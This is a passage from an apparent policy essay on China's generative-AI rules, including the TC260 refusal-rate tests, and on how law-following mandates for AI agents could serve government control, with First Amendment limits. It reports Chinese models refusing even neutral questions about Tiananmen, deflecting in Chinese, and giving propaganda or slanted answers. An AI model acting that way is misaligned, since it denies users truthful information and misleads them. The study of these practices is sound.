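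A stricter draft from April 2023 threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and set goals that companies had to meet in every case, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final text dropped those fines and requires companies to take effective measures rather than guarantee results, a shift from an outcome duty towards a design duty. Most penalties now come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

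### How a company tests its model

The Interim Measures do not explain how to check a model for socialist values. TC260, a national standards committee, filled this gap in February 2024 with a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 and kept that document's main figures. Its English version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but regulators use it when they handle filings, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it.

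The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

A company first samples each source of training data, both before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if too much of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification software or human checks. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it weekly.

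The company also writes questions to draw out each of the 31 risks, and both people and software grade the model's answers. Two more sets of questions test whether the model refuses when it should and answers when it should. The company should update its questions at least once a month.

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
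| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
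| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test matters because a model that refused everything would pass the two before it. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot block every political word and has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

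A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 risky questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that users are deliberately provoking, but not for an agent that decides disability claims. The company also writes the test questions itself. Under the 2024 document, it could assess itself or hire an outside body, and the managers responsible for the company, its safety work and its legal review had to sign a self-assessment.

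Once the service is running, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose and announce its own. The 2024 document also banned training on information that China blocks online, but the new standard's rules on data sources omit this ban.

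Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Most of the test figures, including both refusal rates, are in an appendix marked "for reference", but the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text.

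### Filing with the regulator

A provider has to file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues describe a "dual filing" system in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), in which the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service through the CAC's provincial office. Under TC260-003, companies were to submit their safety assessment with the service filing. This makes the process much closer to applying for a licence than the word "filing" suggests.

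The process is easier for an app that uses another company's filed model through a programming interface. The owner registers the app with the local CAC office and must show users the model's name and filing number.

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The regime has not stopped companies from launching products. The totals are a poor measure of how strict the reviews are, because they exclude applications that failed or that companies abandoned.

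Officials also act against services already online. In a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, Beijing authorities took action against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed 92,800 pieces of content, according to Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Several studies have found that Chinese models avoid political subjects, and do so differently in Chinese and English. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave four Chinese models requests that varied in political subject and in how likely they were to lead to collective action. When the models did not comply in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese, they more often changed the subject or gave only qualified help, which happened in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would miss these answers.

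The test standard may encourage this behaviour, because a company fails if its model refuses too many questions about China's political system but can pass if the model gives vague or favourable answers. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

The researchers also asked the same four models to judge whether each request could help organise people. One model refused, and the other three correctly classified political criticism with little potential for collective action as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. So misclassifying such criticism as a call to protest is probably not why these models refuse it.

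*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) covers inaccurate answers as well as refusals. Its reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. Each model handled these subjects differently. In one group of 64 answers, the reviewers classed 29 as propaganda. In a wider comparison, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused to answer or gave slanted answers when asked the same questions in Chinese.

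The same study varied how provocative the questions were. Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording grew more extreme. Refusals meant to block harmful requests should follow Phi-4's pattern. Refusing even neutrally worded questions about a topic looks more like censorship.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tries another way to separate censorship from caution. It tested 19 models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests, and compared the results with those for harmless political claims. For ten of the models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower for the claims about China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). The study attributes the low scores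 of two Chinese developers partly to political censorship.

### Regulation or training data?

These studies show a difference between models but cannot prove that the Interim Measures caused it. A model trained on Chinese websites learns from text that censors have already edited, and might repeat official views even if no rule applied to AI. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But refusals also varied with the language of the question. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some apparent refusals only meant that the model did not recognise the person.

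When a model answers a question correctly in English but refuses it in Chinese, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that all the models it examined detected political content but responded to it in very different ways. This suggests that the response depends on developers' later training and not only on gaps in the original data. *InfoOps Bench* found that a filter outside the model blocked some of the answers. Such a filter is the clearest sign of a deliberate choice because a developer has to install it, and Chinese rules give developers an obvious reason to do so.

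Even then, a company might have censored its service without the Interim Measures, because older internet laws already made it responsible for what it published. The effects of regulation and training data also overlap, because the rules specify which data companies must remove. A better test would compare two versions of one model, trained identically except for the steps the rules require, but companies do not publish such pairs.

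### What happens when the models go abroad

The Interim Measures do not apply to someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and offers it to Brazilians. The download does not include any filter that runs on the developer's servers, but the model keeps the behavior it learned in training unless the new operator retrains it. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 model and released a version that answers questions Chinese censors would block.

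Most people who download a model to write code or translate documents have no reason to check its answers about Tiananmen, so its habits on such topics may persist unnoticed in the products they build. Over the past year, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads, ahead of 15.8% for American models, and developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, 凤凰网科技 reports. China's rules for its domestic internet can therefore influence the answers people get in other countries.

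### New rules for agents and companions

In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first to treat agents as a separate subject of regulation. The guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to a bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. They make safety and controllability basic requirements from research through deployment. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) reports that the guidelines also promote agents and name 19 uses for them.

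Newer, more specific national standards on connecting agents to one another provide for identity codes, credentials and authentication, so that a company can check which agent it is dealing with (Zhu, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). These measures resemble the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

On November 6 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. According to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (Zhou, 2026), the notice covers the permissions an agent may use and how it carries out tasks, and calls for risk assessments and better testing before devices connect to the telephone network. Updates to agents already in use will need expert review. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. An agent told to book a taxi, for example, may need to read the user's location,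 open the taxi company's app and spend money. Because permissions can limit each of these actions, the notice comes closer to regulating conduct than the Interim Measures do.

Separate interim measures cover "human-like" services, such as AI companions that simulate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. A December 2025 draft would have required these services to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Beijing was implementing the measures by October 2026, and one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a human-like service.

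Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. They added an article on AI that combines support for research with ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. They also raised the maximum fine for some of the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. Because the Interim Measures refer to this law for penalties, the amendments strengthened the Measures without changing their text.

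China still had no single national law on AI in early November (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on legislation. 凤凰网科技 reports that the government plans safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and rules for important uses. Developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden on them, the government would use transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try products under supervision. The plans could lead to rules on illegal conduct by agents, but the announcement, as reported, did not include a duty to refuse illegal orders.

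### Governing answers and governing conduct

If the chocolate maker were in Shanghai and used its purchasing agent only internally, the Interim Measures would not cover the agent, because the company would not be offering it to the public. The underlying model might still have gone through the tests. The 31 risks include using algorithms or data for monopolistic behaviour, and the standard calls for at least 20 questions on that risk. But the examiners would grade only the model's answers, so the tests would not show whether the agent would refuse to join the hazelnut cartel. If it joined, China's competition law would apply to the company, as it would if a human buyer had made the deal.

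The same exemption would probably cover an agent that ran a prison for the state, which is the kind of agent O'Keefe and colleagues would regulate first. China's rules start with services that could influence the public, and they are most detailed about content that might threaten the state.

China also combines legal duties with political ones. Courts can settle what some of the duties in Article 4 mean, such as the duty to respect copyright. The duty to avoid "harming the nation's image" has no comparable legal boundary, and a company needs the regulator's acceptance to launch a chatbot long before any court could define the phrase. The company's safest course is to train the model to avoid anything an official might dislike.

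### The government's reasons and the critics' case

Under Article 1, the purpose of the Interim Measures is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's rights. For agents, the CAC gives more practical reasons, citing privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions in systems with wide permissions, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). Recent accidents support these concerns. In November, Wang referred to several AI safety incidents around the world that year and said that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

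Critics object mainly to the political content rules. Introducing its translation of TC260-003, CSET noted that some of the listed risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to a tightly censored internet. Someone can support rules on the widely recognised risks, such as privacy rules that protect chatbot users, and still object to political rules that keep those users from learning what their government did in 1989.

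The government can fairly defend rules against fraud or invented medical advice on the grounds that every country bans some content and that a service with hundreds of millions of users can spread falsehoods quickly. Those grounds do not justify suppressing true statements, which is what the tests with factual claims about China measured. Chinese developers and users also have little chance of changing the rules in court, because the courts answer to the Communist Party.

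## Could a mandate become a tool of government control?

A law-following mandate could help a government control its people, because whoever changed the law would also change what AI agents refuse to do. Suppose a country requires all AI agents to refuse to help with crimes, and voters approve because the agents stop a lot of fraud. Ten years later, a new government makes it a crime to publish a newspaper without a licence. Today, police enforcing such a law would have to find the editors, printers and distributors one by one, and some printers would risk printing the papers anyway. Under the mandate, every agent that laid out pages, ordered paper or collected subscriptions would stop working for unlicensed papers as soon as it registered the new law.

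The objection holds even if the government that passes a mandate means well, because the legislators who set its scope cannot control who holds office later. A later government could use the same tools against journalism as effectively as against fraud: the ban on weakening an agent's restraints, the system for updating agents on the law, and banks' refusal to deal with uncertified agents.

### Rules built into products

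O'Keefe and colleagues draw on Lessig's idea of regulating through design, but Lessig also feared that overeager regulators would use technology to restrict people's freedom. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) explained why the danger grows when products stay connected to their makers. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite TV company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of video recorders because the recorders infringed a competitor's patents. They were already in people's homes, but EchoStar could disable the function with a software update. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote.

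Zittrain also worried that governments would need less help from landlords, banks, employers and others who can delay or expose abuses. The FBI once secretly ordered a carmaker to turn a car's built-in microphones into a listening device, and the public found out only because the manufacturer formally objected.

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) distinguishes rules, which tell people what they ought to do, from technology that determines what they can do. After a drone sighting closed Gatwick airport near London for two days in December 2018, some people called for a wider no-fly zone, while others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport. A law-following agent combines the two approaches. The agent follows a rule, but its refusal can limit what its user is able to do. If an editor's agent refuses to order paper, she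 can't buy any unless a supplier will deal with her directly.

### From one law to millions of agents

Democracies can pass terrible laws too. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who hid or helped a person escaping slavery faced up to six months in prison, and many Northerners broke the law. The illustrative clause discussed earlier would have required an AI agent to refuse to book a fugitive's passage to Canada.

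Kolt and colleagues say a well-designed AI system clearly must not comply with laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as an exploitative tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. If agents may ignore the worst laws, somebody has to decide which laws those are, and Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

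A government could also leave a statute alone and change how agents read it. Suppose a ban on "extremist material" has always been applied only to calls to violence. The official who maintains the legal database that agents consult, or who writes the questions for their certification test, could extend the definition to reports of police corruption without a legislative vote. Executive Order 14319 has already turned a US president's views on how AI models should behave into purchasing rules without such a vote. Human officials and lawyers would apply a new reading unevenly, and some would reject it, but agents could all adopt it overnight.

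Courts could cause a similar change by mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Turning a rule into software can also introduce errors. Zittrain describes a US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around censorship but tried to block pornography. It rejected any site with "ass" in its address, including usembassy.state.gov. A modern language model would not make that mistake, but it could make subtler ones that take longer to notice.

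A mandate in one country could affect people in others. If a developer released one model worldwide and trained it to refuse whatever the developer's home country forbids, foreign users would be subject to laws their own parliaments never passed. The developer could avoid this by having the agent look up local law, but then a repressive government would only have to supply its own laws to control what the agent does within its borders. Zittrain warned that technologies that make government power easy to apply would be "portable from one society to the next".

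He saw keeping technology open as a way to pressure authoritarian governments, which would have to accept some of the freedom that came with computers and the internet if they wanted the economic benefits. That argument was stronger in 2008. China already has companies test their chatbots for political compliance, and it developed the tests without needing a Western mandate. If democracies declined to build law-following agents, they would deny China very little, though they might keep a ready-made product from a smaller autocracy.

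### What happened to the wiretapping law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Like a law-following mandate, it makes companies build legal requirements into a product. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and many internet phone services without a new act of Congress.

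In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into phone companies' networks. The hackers accessed at least nine American providers and dozens abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several American companies, they breached the systems that hold wiretap requests. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

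China might have learned from this information whom the United States was watching. An official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) noted that CALEA covers orders to monitor foreign powers and their agents, but would not say which intelligence systems the hackers had entered. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that the hackers also collected records of who was communicating with whom, mostly in the Washington area, and intercepted some people's calls and texts. They targeted officials from both presidential campaigns, according to The Record.

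CALEA accounts for only part of the damage. The headline of the 2024 article indicates that officials believed the campaign had started with broader aims. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also saw the hackers exploiting existing weaknesses in the networks, not using new techniques. Phone companies would have kept call records even without a wiretapping law. But the systems for lawful wiretaps gave foreign spies a place to look for some of the government's own secrets.

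The comparison with AI agents fails in an important way, because CALEA requires companies to provide access to other people's conversations, while a duty to refuse illegal acts gives nobody access to anything. A full list of what an agent refuses to do would mostly repeat public law, so a hacker would gain little by stealing it. A mandate also wouldn't create the ability to update agents remotely, since developers can already change the models they run.

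The comparison works better for features that officials might want to add, such as a duty to report users or an override that makes an agent accept an order. If the government had its own channel for updating agents, a hacker who broke into it could disable refusals in every agent that used it, perhaps including the army's. A mandate does not need any of these features. Developers can build in the rules and auditors can test them without giving officials the ability to alter a running agent.

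### The replies, and how they fare where courts are weak

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if legal systems do not adapt to AI agents, the ultimate ruler may be "the person with the largest army of AI henchmen". Such agents would serve whoever controls them, including a tyrant, so exempting agents from the law would not protect anyone from tyranny.

This reply is convincing for government agents in a country whose courts can stop the government, but weaker where the courts cannot. Suppose a president controls both parliament and the judges, and wants to close a newspaper. AI henchmen would close it immediately. Law-following agents would make him pass a law first, which might delay him a few days and bring some bad publicity. But a mandate on private agents would make things worse for the newspaper's editor, because her own agent, which could otherwise help her keep publishing, would have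 to refuse. In a repressive state, the reply therefore gives some support to a mandate for government agents but none to one for private agents.

Supporters can also point out that constitutional law binds governments, so a law-following agent would refuse an unconstitutional order to jail a journalist. But some constitutions contain guarantees that no court will enforce. The Soviet constitution of 1936, for example, guaranteed freedom of speech and of the press. An agent that predicted how Soviet courts would rule would have ignored those guarantees. If it had relied on its own reading of the text instead, it would have refused many of the state's orders, and the state would have replaced it.

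Another reply is that an agent can refuse illegal acts without having to carry out every legal order. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, treats the rule of law mainly as a limit on AI systems, one that "does not require executing every lawful request". For example, a developer could build an agent that follows the law but refuses to identify protesters from photographs, even where identifying them is legal.

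This distinction is sound, but it may make little difference in practice. The agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose are loyal within the law, so they would generally carry out lawful orders unless the developer gave them other limits. Some laws also require people to act. If a statute obliges employers to report staff who attend a banned rally, an agent in the personnel office could break the law by doing nothing. A mandate should therefore cover only acts, not omissions, as the illustrative clause does.

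In a country without independent courts, a ruler could still make it an offence to supply an agent that refuses official orders. Even in the United States, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

*Position* also argues that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud, theft, bribery and intimidation, rather than civil disobedience against unjust laws. It says AI should not help with self-interested crimes even where they are common. This argument holds up better in countries with weak courts. If officials there routinely demand bribes, agents that refuse to arrange them could benefit the citizens whom the courts fail to protect. A mandate could achieve this with a short list of offences.

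### Which safeguards would hold?

A short list of serious offences is the most useful safeguard, as long as it does not grow automatically. The illustrative clause would expand whenever a legislature created a new crime punishable by prison. A statute could instead name offences as they were defined on the day it passed. The government would then need a separate vote to make agents refuse to help unlicensed newspapers, and its opponents would know what that vote would do. But the list might miss new kinds of fraud until the legislature updated it.

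Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow international human rights law, including where domestic law violates it. This is fairly safe for a government agent that can use human rights law only to refuse orders, because a person can review the refusal. A private agent might have to go further and help the editor break her country's law. Human rights treaties allow some limits on speech to protect national security and public order, so the government would say that its press law complied. An independent court could decide whether it did. Without one, the developer would have to decide, and it could lose its licence if it decided against the state.

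Independent courts are also the best protection against officials who change how agents interpret the law. A legislature could require a court to approve any major new interpretation before agents adopted it, and let anyone affected challenge it. The random panel of judges that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would make it harder to choose a friendly judge, but it would not help if the government had appointed all the judges.

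Publishing the rules that AI agents must follow would make it harder for a government to change them secretly. *Technological management and the rule of law* (Brownsword, 2016) considers whether the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality can apply to control by technology. Those principles include that laws should be public, clear and generally not retroactive. A mandate could require developers to publish the list of offences, the instructions based on it and the date of every change. Journalists could then notice if the meaning of "extremist material" changed. However, publication would not stop a government willing to censor openly.

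Expiry dates would force later legislatures to reconsider the mandate, but they can be a weak safeguard. Congress put an expiry date on the Patriot Act's power to demand business records, then renewed the power several times before letting it lapse in 2020. Even if a mandate expired, agents trained to refuse certain requests would keep refusing until someone retrained them.

A mandate should also state that agents have no duty to report their users. Even then, if agents recorded every refusal under the user's name, the police could demand a list of everyone who had tried to help the newspaper. But regulators need some records to trace harm back to an agent. One compromise would be to keep full records for government work and other high-risk uses, and quickly delete the refused requests of ordinary private users, which would also protect those requests from hackers like Salt Typhoon.

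Where courts are weak, safeguards that rely on a judge or regulator would probably fail first. A fixed list of offences and the absence of user records would last longer, because the government would have to pass a new law or build a new system to get around them.

### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, the First Amendment may limit what the government can stop an agent from saying and what it can make a developer build. The best-known case on AI output, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output.

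In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims against the company and Google to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that she let the company invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The case later settled, leaving the question open. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. A case against OpenAI raising similar arguments is still in its early stages, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

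Whether AI output counts as speech under the First Amendment would affect how easily a government could misuse a mandate. FIRE, a free speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. EFF, a digital rights group, says the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. An American court would almost certainly strike down a law that required newspapers to have a licence. If AI output were not speech, Congress might instead try to forbid agents to write articles for unlicensed papers. The papers' editors could still argue that this violated their own right to publish.

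The First Amendment would not protect much of what a law-following mandate forbids. Breaking into a computer is conduct rather than speech, and an email that fixes prices is part of a crime. Lyons (2026) notes in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the law may still punish AI output whose content the First Amendment does not protect.

Advice about breaking the law is harder to classify, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a mandate could forbid it. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it said that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act is unprotected. A mandate could therefore probably bar an agent from helping with a specific fraud,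 but probably not from explaining how tax evasion works. Zittrain adds that American courts are especially hostile to any restriction that stops speech before it occurs, and that a design rule meant to prevent speech might count as one.

Developers may also restrict their models because they fear lawsuits. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and warns that broad liability for chatbot advice would lead companies to limit what their models can say.

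A developer might also argue that a mandate forces it to express the government's views. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way to unlock the phone before the court ruled on Apple's objection.

Both sides can cite earlier cases. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. On this basis, a duty to refuse fraud would be easier to defend than a duty to give the official account of a disputed election. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies' choices about which posts to show can be expression. A developer could argue that choosing a model's values is expression too.

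A mandate limited to the government's own agents would raise fewer of these questions. A government can generally decide what its staff and software say on its behalf, and it can set conditions for the products it buys. But it may not punish a supplier for its opinions, which the California court found the government had done to Anthropic.
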